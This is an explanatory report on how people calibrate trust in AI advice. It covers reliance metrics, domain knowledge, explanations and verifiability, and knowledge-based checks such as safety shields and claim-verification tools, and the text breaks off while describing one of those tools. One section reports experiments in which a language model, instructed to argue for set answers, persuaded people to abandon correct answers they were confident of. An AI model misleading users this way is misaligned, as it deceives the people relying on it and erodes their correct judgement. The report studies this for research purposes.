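# Using domain knowledge to judge when to trust an AI system

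## What does it mean to trust an AI system the right amount?

People now take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems on medicine, law, money and many other subjects. The advice is often right and sometimes wrong. Each time, people have to decide whether to follow it, usually without knowing the correct answer.

For example, a doctor might be treating a patient for a urinary tract infection when a decision-support system recommends trimethoprim, a common antibiotic that is usually a sensible choice for such infections. But this patient already takes methotrexate for arthritis, and the two drugs together can stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells. A doctor who knows about the interaction and notices the methotrexate will prescribe something else, while one who doesn't will see no difference between this recommendation and the dozens of good ones before it.

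Researchers use *trust* to mean the doctor's belief that the system will give good outputs, and they usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Reliance* is whether she follows the output. If she follows a wrong output and prescribes the trimethoprim, that is *overreliance*. Rejecting a right output is *underreliance*. For example, shaken by the near miss, she might reject trimethoprim for the next patient, who would have done well on it. To avoid both errors, she needs *domain knowledge*, which is knowledge of the task's subject, including its facts, mechanisms, limits and context. Domain knowledge includes the fact that methotrexate and trimethoprim interact, but not how engineers trained the system, which is knowledge about AI and may help her in other ways.

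*Trust calibration* is the match between a user's trust and the system's actual reliability, both overall and case by case. AI researchers also use "calibration" to describe a model's probabilities. Many systems attach a probability to each output, and engineers call a model calibrated if those probabilities match how often the outputs are correct, so that about 80% of outputs marked 80% likely are correct. Users may ignore a calibrated model's probabilities, and they can learn from experience how far to trust a model that gives none. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and computers answering questions together, treats well-calibrated model confidence as a requirement for appropriate reliance, the field's term for following right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. That goes a little far, since a doctor who spots the methotrexate can reject the advice without a probability.

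### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on industrial automation from long before chatbots. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed work on autopilots, process control and similar machinery, where trusting too much and trusting too little had both done damage. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude based on beliefs about the machine, and reliance as behaviour. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to engage it or because it takes more effort than it saves.

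Their account of how well trust fits a machine's capability has several parts. One is *calibration*, which they use in a narrower sense to mean how closely the level of trust matches the level of capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, good calibration is the diagonal line. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

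*Resolution* is how finely a person's trust follows differences in a system's capability. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on common infections and 55% of the time on rare ones, but a doctor estimates 80% and 75%. Neither estimate is absurd, but her resolution is poor because her trust differs by only five points between two tasks on which the system's accuracy differs by 40.

*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, the doctor trusts the system's choice of drug and its dose calculations to different degrees. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes as the system's capability changes from one moment or situation to the next. If the system doesn't account for other medication, the methotrexate is a situation in which its capability drops. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which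 applies Lee and See's terms to lawyers, argues that professionals can verify outputs in proportion to the risk only if they know which tasks the tool does well and which it does poorly.

Trust can be right on average and still be useless for judging a particular case. If a system gives the right output in 80 cases out of 100 and a doctor believes exactly that, her trust is perfectly calibrated overall. But she is 80% confident in the recommendation for every patient, so she has no reason to treat any one recommendation differently from the rest. If she follows them all, she accepts all 20 wrong ones. If she tries to act on her doubt by following 80 picked at random, she will on average accept 16 wrong ones and reject 16 right ones.

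Whether she can do better depends on the kind of error the system makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which have no pattern that a person could detect, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, her best policy is to always follow the system if it is better than she is on average, and never follow it if it is worse. Systematic errors leave room for judgement because someone with the relevant knowledge can anticipate them. For example, a system that ignores other medication will make the same mistake for every patient on methotrexate.

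### Repaired and spoiled answers

To measure this kind of judgement, researchers need to know what the user would have answered without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer twice, once before they see the AI's output and once after. Their two measures use only the cases where the first answer and the AI's output differ and one of the two is right.

One reason for the restriction is that many studies simply count how often people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, so a user who never looks at the AI's output still gets credit for "accepting" it whenever the two happen to agree. Another reason is ethical, since missing a cancer because a wrong output changed the physician's mind is a different kind of failure from missing one she would not have found unaided.

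The two measures are:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)**: of the cases where the user starts wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the user switches to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)**: of the cases where the user starts right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the user keeps their own answer.

In an invented example, a user's initial answer differs from an AI system's in 60 cases. The AI is right in 40 of them, and the user is right in the other 20.

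| User's first answer | AI's output | What the user does | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Answer repaired | 26 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Underreliance | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Right answer kept | 13 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance, answer spoiled | 7 |

RAIR is 26/40 and RSR is 13/20, so both are 65%. With the AI's help, the user corrected 26 wrong answers and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones, which raised the number of right answers from 20 to 39.

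The AI alone would have done better, even though the user's result looks like a success. It was right in 40 of the 60 cases, so a user who followed it blindly would have got one more answer right than the user who exercised judgement. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the person using the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The user in the example falls short because cases where the AI is right are twice as common as cases where it is wrong, and a 65% success rate on each does not make up for that.

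The two rates need to be read together, because someone who always switches scores 100% on RAIR and zero on RSR, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection, and found that people took up correct advice that contradicted them in only 34% of cases, but kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in 80%. In other words, they switched 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. That difference is modest, so the 80% mostly reflects reluctance to change one's mind rather than skill at catching errors. An aid can also push the two rates in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR.

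### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

In many experiments, people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the AI more. Yet accepting wrong outputs accounts for the largest share of their losses, which suggests that they should have followed it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance fails to separate how often a person follows the AI from which cases they follow it in.

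They start from the *reliance level*, the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. In the example above it is 33 out of 60, or 55%. They then compare the person's score with three others:

- The *baseline* is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the person's first answer.
- The *benchmark*, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's output, works out correctly which answer is likelier to pay off, and picks it.
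- The *constrained benchmark*, Rᵐ, is the score of the same ideal decision-maker when she must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but may choose the best cases in which to do so.

With B for the real person's score and Δ for the gap between benchmark and baseline, the two losses are:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss measures how much worse decisions get when people follow the AI too much or too little. Discrimination loss measures how much worse they get when people fail to tell which cases the AI would judge better than they would.

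In the invented example, we can score one point for each right answer and assume that the available information always reveals whether the user or the AI is right. Real tasks rarely meet this assumption, and the benchmark is lower when they don't. Here the benchmark is 60 and the baseline is 40, so Δ is 20. An ideal decision-maker who may follow the AI only 33 times would choose 33 cases where it is right and keep her own answer in the rest, getting 53 right answers. The user in the example got 39. Of the 21 answers lost against the benchmark, 7 come from following the AI too seldom and 14 from following it in the wrong cases. As shares of Δ, the reliance loss is 0.35 and the discrimination loss is 0.70, so persuading this user to trust the system more would address the smaller loss.

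Guo and colleagues count payoffs instead of errors because some errors matter more than others. For example, if the AI and the person were about equally likely to be right, it makes little difference whether the person followed the AI or their own judgment.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which used questions from the US law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations did not improve results, and suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. The ideal score is an upper estimate, but a more cautious approximation led to the same conclusion.

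Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that models how people pick out a signal from noise, makes a similar distinction. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the theory to separate a user's *sensitivity* (the ability to tell correct recommendations from mistaken ones) from their *criterion* (how much evidence they demand before accepting a recommendation). A general warning that AI makes mistakes may well raise a doctor's criterion, but it doesn't help the doctor see which recommendation is mistaken.

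### Why a questionnaire cannot show calibration

Trust questionnaires measure how far people agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", often on a scale from 1 to 7. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that calibration is a relation between trust and reliability (XAI stands for explainable AI). A questionnaire measures only trust. A rating of 6 may suit a system that is nearly always right, but it would be much too high for one that is right half the time. There is also no obvious way to convert a 6 into an expected success rate. Many studies collect a single rating for the whole system, which can't reflect differences between cases.

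Ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on the AI did follow its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation (a correlation of 0.425). In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations raised RAIR from about 30% to 39%, but average trust ratings were almost identical with and without explanations, at 4.4 and 4.45 out of 7.

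A high rating does not necessarily mean that a person is careless. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

People may also withhold trust that a system has earned. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people took part in a simulated session with a human course adviser, who in some versions had an AI assistant. Every version ended with a correct schedule. Trust in the adviser reasonably fell when the adviser made a visible mistake, but trust in the AI did not rise to match when it caught the mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of appropriate reliance, concludes that ratings of trust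 and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

### When there is no agreed right answer

RAIR, RSR and the two losses all require someone to know which answer was right or what each choice was worth. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions have no such reference point. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about distance, but such measures can't show whether distance was the right thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues' framework, which they argue works only once the decision problem is settled.

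The objection is strong for questions such as whether to treat a frail patient aggressively, where much depends on what the patient wants, but much weaker for factual questions such as whether two drugs interact. Most medical decisions involve both kinds of question, and a user can check the factual parts even when the decision as a whole has no single right answer.

A single verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" is a poor measure of how much someone relies on a chatbot. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a language model's answer may be partly right, that a user may accept its argument but reject its recommendation, and that the model's influence can build up over a long exchange. They suggest, among other things, measuring which parts of an answer people adopt.

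### What a user can go on

A user who cannot look up the right answer still has some evidence about whether to follow an output. One kind is the system's track record, which Lee and See group under *performance*. A doctor who has seen how 200 of the system's recommendations turned out has good grounds for a general level of trust. If she has kept count by type of case, she can also adjust her trust to each type, which gives it some resolution. But the record describes groups of cases and may include no patient like the one in front of her.

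The system's stated confidence can differ from one output to the next, which makes it more useful for judging single cases. Its value depends on whether it is calibrated. With language models, wording is also a problem because people tend to read an unhedged statement as a confident one. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users can mistake polish for reliability.

This report is about the remaining kind of evidence, which is how well the output fits what is known about the subject. The doctor who rejects the trimethoprim compares the recommendation with what she knows about two drugs and finds that it cannot be right for this patient. She doesn't need statistics about the system or a probability from it to do this.

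## Why does catching a wrong output take knowledge of the subject?

A system's track record helps only people who find out how its advice turned out, and often they never do, or only years later. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a pension will learn the result late, and that result will also depend on many other things. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what people learn about an assistant with and without feedback.

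Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were tricky, and students got about half right. Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation they could change their answer. The first four conversations established the model's track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the person's own answer.

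In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had been unsure about. On that question, the model persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students and no feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Without feedback, the model was about as likely to persuade students after four wrong answers as after four right ones.

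Experiment 3 was a harder test. The fifth question was now the one that each of 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model was always arguing for a wrong answer. Among those who had conversations with it, these shares gave in:

| | Model right in the first four conversations | Model wrong in the first four conversations |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
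| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. The 67% matters more because these students had good evidence that the model was reliable, and the model led two in three of them to abandon a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. A track record shows how often a system is wrong, but it doesn't show which of its answers are wrong.

Experiment 4 compared a language model with human advisers, and participants always received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. They relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, before it had any track record, and relied on it less only when they saw it make mistakes.

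Participants' own knowledge gave them some protection. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the model could persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in a right answer, but 60% of people who were 90% confident in one. Confidence in a wrong answer made much less difference. But people can't rely on confidence alone, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the model. When students who received no feedback resisted a false claim, they were no warier of the model in the next conversation.

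Unlike most assistants, the model in these experiments was trying to mislead people, and participants lost nothing by being wrong. Both factors may have made the results worse than they would be in ordinary use. But the lack of feedback is typical of ordinary use, and it leaves people to judge each output on its merits.

### What an explanation can reveal

Designers have long hoped that explanations would help with this. If a system displays why it made a prediction, the user should be able to see when the reasons are bad. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that this works only if the user already knows something about the subject. They start by separating three things that a person might understand:

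- The **task decision boundary**, *f*, is the true relation between inputs and answers. For a set of symptoms, it gives the disease that the patient really has.
- The **model decision boundary**, *g*, is the relation between inputs and the model's predictions. For the same symptoms, it gives the disease that the model will name.
- **Model error**, *z*, marks where the two differ. It is 1 for an input *X* if *f(X)* ≠ *g(X)*, and 0 otherwise.

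Standard methods compute an explanation from *g* alone. A feature-based explanation, for example, shows which parts of the input counted most for or against a prediction, which the software finds by probing the model. This helps a person who can't see the prediction guess it, so it improves their understanding of *g*. But a user deciding whether to follow a prediction can already see it. They need to know whether *f* gives the same answer, and the explanation was computed without using *f* or *z*.

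The proof assumes that the model makes the best prediction it can from the input, so the explanation can't contain useful evidence that the model failed to use. Under that assumption, someone who knows nothing about the subject can do no better than follow the model, with or without an explanation. The person and the AI can therefore achieve *complementary performance*, meaning that together they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, only if the person knows something about the subject. The result concerns tasks such as predicting who will reoffend, where people don't know the answers. In tasks such as naming the object in a photograph, people can usually see the model's mistakes without an explanation.

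Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate the point with an alien who has to sort articles by topic but can't read any human language. A model highlights the word "basketball" and predicts "sports". The alien learns that this string of characters makes the model predict "sports", but not whether the string has anything to do with sport.

A person who does know the language can use the highlight to judge *relevance*, which is whether the model used the right information, and *mechanism*, which is whether it used that information in the right direction. A model that treats more education as a reason to expect reoffending fails on mechanism. In the trimethoprim example, suppose the system shows that the symptoms and the urine test counted towards prescribing the drug and that the patient's other medication had no effect. A doctor who knows about methotrexate will see that the system should have considered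 it, but a doctor who doesn't will think the recommendation is sound.

Even learning what the model does depends on an accurate explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people tried to work out an AI's rule from explanations of varying correctness. When the explanations were 100% correct, 14 participants could state the rule, and at 85%, 17 could. At 70%, only 4 could, and at 55%, only 2. This accuracy is hard to guarantee for large models. In a 2023 blog post, Jessica Hullman describes a talk in which Ulrike Luxburg argued that the guarantees behind popular explanation methods hold for simple models, which hardly need explaining. In a model with many interacting features, a score for one feature averages over so many combinations that it means little.

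Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used a person's age and education to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000. Participants saw an AI prediction, with a highlight on whichever of the two features had supposedly influenced it more. For 106 of them, the researchers replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", which took away most of what they could know about the task. This group agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the people who saw the real names.

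The researchers then looked at the 70 participants who believed that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. When the prediction fitted these beliefs, 90.71% agreed with it if the AI had highlighted education and 83.57% if it had highlighted age. When the prediction went against their beliefs, about a quarter agreed, whichever feature the AI had highlighted. So people mainly compared the prediction with their beliefs, and the explanation made a difference of about seven points. The researchers note that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems. It measured agreement with made-up predictions, so it shows that knowledge gives people grounds to disagree with an AI, but not that they disagree in the right cases.

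### How people decide to override a prediction

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, listened to 26 people thinking aloud as they decided whether to follow an AI. Half guessed incomes from census profiles, and half guessed professions from online biographies. Each person judged 16 cases alone and then again with an AI's prediction, which was wrong in 6 of them.

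In this study, "intuition" means any belief that a person brings to the task, from expertise to a gut feeling. Some participants had a strong intuition about the outcome. One saw that the AI had put a truck driver in the wrong income group, recalled that hauling goods is hard and well-paid work, and said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." People with a weak intuition about the outcome examined the explanation more closely and tended to defer to the AI if they found nothing wrong with it.

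Others overrode the AI because of an intuition about *features*. They thought it had given age too little weight, or noticed that it had picked up "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct". They often combined details in ways the explanation didn't, such as inferring someone's career stage from their age, education and job together.

Participants also had intuitions about the *limits of AI*. For instance, they discounted predictions that seemed to rest on gender or that concerned an unusual case. An AI's mistakes on similar cases were another warning sign, and some kinds of explanation made these mistakes easier to notice than others.

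Each participant saw two kinds. One was feature-based. The other showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. Feature-based explanations did not clearly improve accuracy over working alone, and they made people worse at the cases that the AI got wrong. With examples, accuracy rose from about 60% to 71% in both tasks. The case counts show where the difference lay:

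| | Income, features | Income, examples | Biographies, features | Biographies, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone, AI wrong: kept the right answer (RSR) | 43% | 50% | 41% | 75% |
| Wrong alone, AI right: switched to the right answer (RAIR) | 71% | 67% | 72% | 58% |

Each figure rests on only 14 to 24 decisions, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. Feature displays seem to have made it harder for people to use their own knowledge. When coloured words filled a biography, participants scanned the colours instead of reading the text. Some also rejected correct predictions over trivial disagreements about how much weight a feature deserved.

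The examples, by contrast, could warn participants of a wrong output even if they knew little about incomes or professions. In 23 decisions, the AI was wrong about the current case and about both similar cases shown as examples, and participants got 20 of them right. The AI was never wrong about both examples when it was right about the current case. The five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples.

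This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only explanations that come from the model alone. The examples included correct answers, which are information about *f*, so in effect they gave each participant a small track record for similar cases. When someone has recorded the correct answers to similar cases, a system can give users a warning they couldn't have produced themselves. Users still need some knowledge of the subject to judge whether the cases are similar.

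### Answers that a person can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. In its main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze, and the user has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. She then has to solve only the mazes where the path fails, so she and the AI together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

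However, the explanation has to fit the question. A path that crosses a wall shows that the AI's solution is bad, but not that the maze has no solution. A user who asks which of three exits is nearest needs to see the shortest path to each, not just a path to one. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Einstein was born, but a user shown highlighted praise from a film review still can't tell whether the review is positive, because the critic may pan the film later on.

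On this view, an explanation constructed after the fact works as well as one that describes how the AI reached its answer, provided it shows that the answer is correct. But the user has to know enough to recognise a correct answer. Fok and Weld take this condition from research on human groups, where a member who has the right answer can convince the others only if they know enough to recognise it. Recognising the answer usually takes less knowledge than finding it. A doctor might not have thought of a rare diagnosis, but once a system proposes it, she can check it against the patient's symptoms and test results.

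Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation did not enable verification, and the human–AI team beat both the person alone and the AI alone in only three, where it also did so without explanations. In the other five of the 29, which involved quiz questions, reading comprehension and mazes, the explanation did enable verification, and the team beat both every time. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the experiments themselves after the results were known, and they could easily have classified a borderline case to fit their theory.

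A later experiment fits the theory. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but rejection of wrong advice did not improve (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). The explanations gave reasons for a verdict on the price but no way to confirm it. Even the most accurate group, at 66.9%, did worse than the AI alone.

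In the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, which deliberately included extra cases that the AI got wrong, people with examples scored 71% when the AI scored 62.5%. This seems to go against the theory, since nobody can verify a stranger's income from two similar strangers, but the advantage depends on those extra cases. On ordinary cases, the two models were right 80.8% and 75.4% of the time. If participants had handled right and wrong outputs just as well on an ordinary mix, they would have scored about 81% and 76%, no better than the AI alone.

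The ability to check an answer also helps only people who use it. Many of the questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments were matters of logic or arithmetic that a careful person could have worked through, yet the model still persuaded people to give up correct answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) started from the assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail, but the data showed that they had not. An explanation can even replace a check. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking suggested that people looked at the explanation at the expense of the shift plan they were supposed to be judging.

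### How much a check is worth

Few checks of an AI system's output are as conclusive as tracing a path through a maze. A doctor who knows about drug interactions will catch some bad prescriptions, miss others and occasionally suspect a good one. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much the result of such a check should change our confidence in the output.

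Suppose that a system is right with probability *p* = 0.8. The user compares each output with what she knows and flags those that don't seem to fit. She flags wrong outputs at a rate of *h* = 0.6 and right ones at a rate of *f* = 0.1 (this *f* is a rate of false alarms, not the task boundary above). Out of 1,000 outputs:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
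| Passes the check | 720 | 80 | 800 | 0.9 |
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 | 0.4 |

As formulas:

P(right | passes) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − h)] = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9

P(right | flagged) = pf / [pf + (1 − p)h] = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4

Before the check, every output had the same 80% chance of being right, but now the user has a reason to treat them differently. If each question has only two possible answers, she can accept the outputs that pass and take the opposite answer for those she flags. That gives her 720 + 120 = 840 right answers, compared with 800 for the AI alone, even though her check misses 40% of the errors.

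Whether she should overrule a flagged output depends on how often the system is right. With two possible answers, overruling gives the right answer more often than not only if *h*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If the system is right 80% of the time, she must flag wrong outputs at more than 4 times the rate at which she flags right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, she must flag them at more than 19 times that rate. In the example, she flags wrong outputs at 6 times the rate of right ones, so a flagged output from the 95% system would still be right 76% of the time. She would do better to look it up than to overrule it.

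The user will also accept 80 wrong outputs that pass her check. The usual definition counts each of these as overreliance, even though she acted reasonably. Fok and Weld call this scoring *outcome-graded*. They prefer a *strategy-graded* standard, under which relying on the AI is appropriate if it could be expected to do better than the person. Hullman makes the same objection to outcome-grading. The objection is fair for single decisions, since nobody should blame a doctor for following advice that was 90% likely to be right. But measuring *h* and *f* still requires counting outcomes over many cases.

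### When the user and the system make the same mistakes

The check in the example works because the user flags wrong outputs more often than right ones. Suppose she learned her medicine from the same outdated guidelines that were in the system's training data. Its outdated doses will look correct to her. If *h* falls to 0.1, she flags 20 of the 200 wrong outputs and 80 of the 800 right ones. An output is then right with probability 0.8 whether she passes it (720/900) or flags it (80/100), so the check doesn't help her distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. If she overrules the outputs she flags, she ends up with 740 right answers instead of 800.

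The check is even worse when a user believes a popular myth about the subject, because she will pass outputs that repeat the myth and flag those that correct it. Then *h* is lower than *f*, and an output she flags is more likely to be right than one she passes. The check feels the same to her in all these cases.

Case counts from Chen, Liao and colleagues' study suggest that people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as an AI. Across both tasks, participants working alone were wrong in 56% of the cases that the AI got wrong, but in only 30% of those that it got right. Some cases are probably hard for everyone, which makes the AI's errors harder to catch, just as a shared misconception does.

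In the income task, which had two possible answers, a participant's first guess can serve as the check, with any disagreement counting as a flag. This gives *h* = 0.41 and *f* = 0.27. If a system is right 80% of the time, its output would be right about 83% of the time when it agreed with the participant's guess and about 72% of the time when it disagreed. So a lay person's guess at a stranger's income barely helps, and it would never justify overruling such a system. Specialist knowledge that bears directly on the error, as with methotrexate, should separate right outputs from wrong ones much better, and so should facts about the case that the system never received.

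People tend not to allow for this overlap. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate assessments by the AI, one from the photographs and one from the specifications. Seeing both made people more likely to accept right advice (74.7%, up from 69.8%) and less likely to reject wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The effect came from the cars on which the assessments agreed. People took the agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from the same model and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

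## What can be built into a system so that its outputs can be checked against what is known?

A doctor who doesn't know that methotrexate and trimethoprim interact can't catch the bad prescription herself, but designers can put that knowledge into the system. A *knowledge-based component* is a part of a system that holds explicit knowledge of the subject and shows how an output stands to it. There are four main kinds:

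| Component | What it stores | What gets compared | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and limits | Conditions that an output must meet, such as a maximum dose | The output and each condition | The broken condition, or a replacement output |
| Knowledge graph | Facts in the form subject, relation, object, such as "albendazole, treats, lymphatic filariasis" | Each claim in an answer and the stored facts | A verdict on each claim, with the matching fact |
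| Retrieved documents | Guidelines or research papers | Each claim and the most relevant passages | A verdict or a correction, with the passage |
| Named concepts | Features that experts use, such as bone spurs on an X-ray | The model's estimate of each feature and what the user sees in the input | The estimates behind a prediction, which the user can correct |

A knowledge graph usually comes with an *ontology*, which defines the kinds of things and relations the graph may contain, for example that albendazole is a drug and that drugs can treat diseases.

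The value of a component, like that of a user's own checks, depends on how often it flags wrong outputs and how often it flags right ones.

### Rules and limits

The simplest component for the doctor's problem is a rule that blocks trimethoprim for anyone who takes methotrexate. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for machines that a model controls, called a *safety shield*. Engineers write the safety requirements in a formal language. The shield checks each action the model proposes against these requirements and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. In another design, the shield removes unsafe actions before the model chooses.

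A shield can prevent harm without any judgement from the user. But if it replaces outputs silently, the user never learns how often the model was wrong. To help her judge how much to trust the model, the system would have to show her the original output and the rule it broke.

Rules also cover only what somebody has written down, and writing them by hand is slow. VERDICT, a system that *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes, uses a language model to turn written criteria into rules. It decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial:

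1. A language model breaks the trial's criteria into small conditions and combines them in a logical formula.
2. The model searches the patient's record for the value of each condition. It marks a value as *observed* if the record gives it, *imputed* if a stated policy supplies a default, and *unresolved* if neither does.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together, decides whether the patient is eligible.
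4. A second solver finds the *pivotal conditions*, the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision.
5. The language model puts the result into words.

In a simplified example, a trial requires stage IV cancer and adequate kidney function. The patient has stage III cancer, and her record contains no kidney test. No kidney test result could make her eligible, so the solver rejects her and identifies the cancer stage as the pivotal condition. If her cancer progresses to stage IV, the solver accepts her, and VERDICT reports that it has assumed adequate kidney function, so her doctor knows which test to order.

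VERDICT was somewhat more accurate than systems that leave the decision to a language model. On 363 patient-trial pairs, its F1 score was 0.828, compared with 0.776 for the best of the other systems using the same model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines *precision* (here, the share of accepted patients who are eligible) with *recall* (the share of eligible patients the system accepts).

The systems differed more in their explanations. The researchers edited patient records so that a language model's stated reasons for rejecting someone no longer applied. The best of the other systems then changed its decision only 65% of the time. Some of the edits were faulty (a clinician judged about 80% of a sample valid), but many of the stated reasons evidently hadn't determined the decision. Changing VERDICT's pivotal conditions always reverses its decision, because the solver derives the conditions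 and the decision from the same formula.

That guarantee doesn't cover the formula itself. If the language model misreads a criterion, the solver will draw valid conclusions from the wrong rule. *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims* (Farrugia and Dingli, 2026) measured how well a small language model translated sentences into logic, scoring each translation from 0 to 1 by how closely its structure matched a reference formula. The average score was 0.853 on a general benchmark and 0.801 on 50 medical claims, but only 0.479 on claims about drug interactions.

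The last figure is rough because there were only six interaction claims. The pattern still makes sense, because the model did very well on sentences such as "All beta-blockers reduce heart rate", and an interaction is more complex, relating at least two drugs and an effect. Every translation was grammatical, so the software could not detect the errors.

VERDICT's translations, which came from a newer model, were much better. An audit found 94.3% of the criteria fully correct. Of the 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with the benchmark, only 10 were due to misreadings, while 31 arose because the two handled missing information differently. VERDICT links each condition to the original text so that a user can compare them. Its developers warn that a solver's reasoning may look authoritative even when it starts from a subtle misreading.

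### Matching claims to a knowledge graph

TripleCheck, a tool from the pharmaceutical company Novo Nordisk, checks biomedical answers against two sources at once. González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025) designed it for *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. The main example in *TripleCheck* is a sentence with two claims, that vitamin B12 deficiency raises levels of homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, and that homocysteine is a risk factor for heart disease.

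TripleCheck first breaks the sentence into triples, which have the same form as the facts in the graph:

- (vitamin B12 deficiency, increases, homocysteine levels)
- (homocysteine, is a risk factor for, heart disease)

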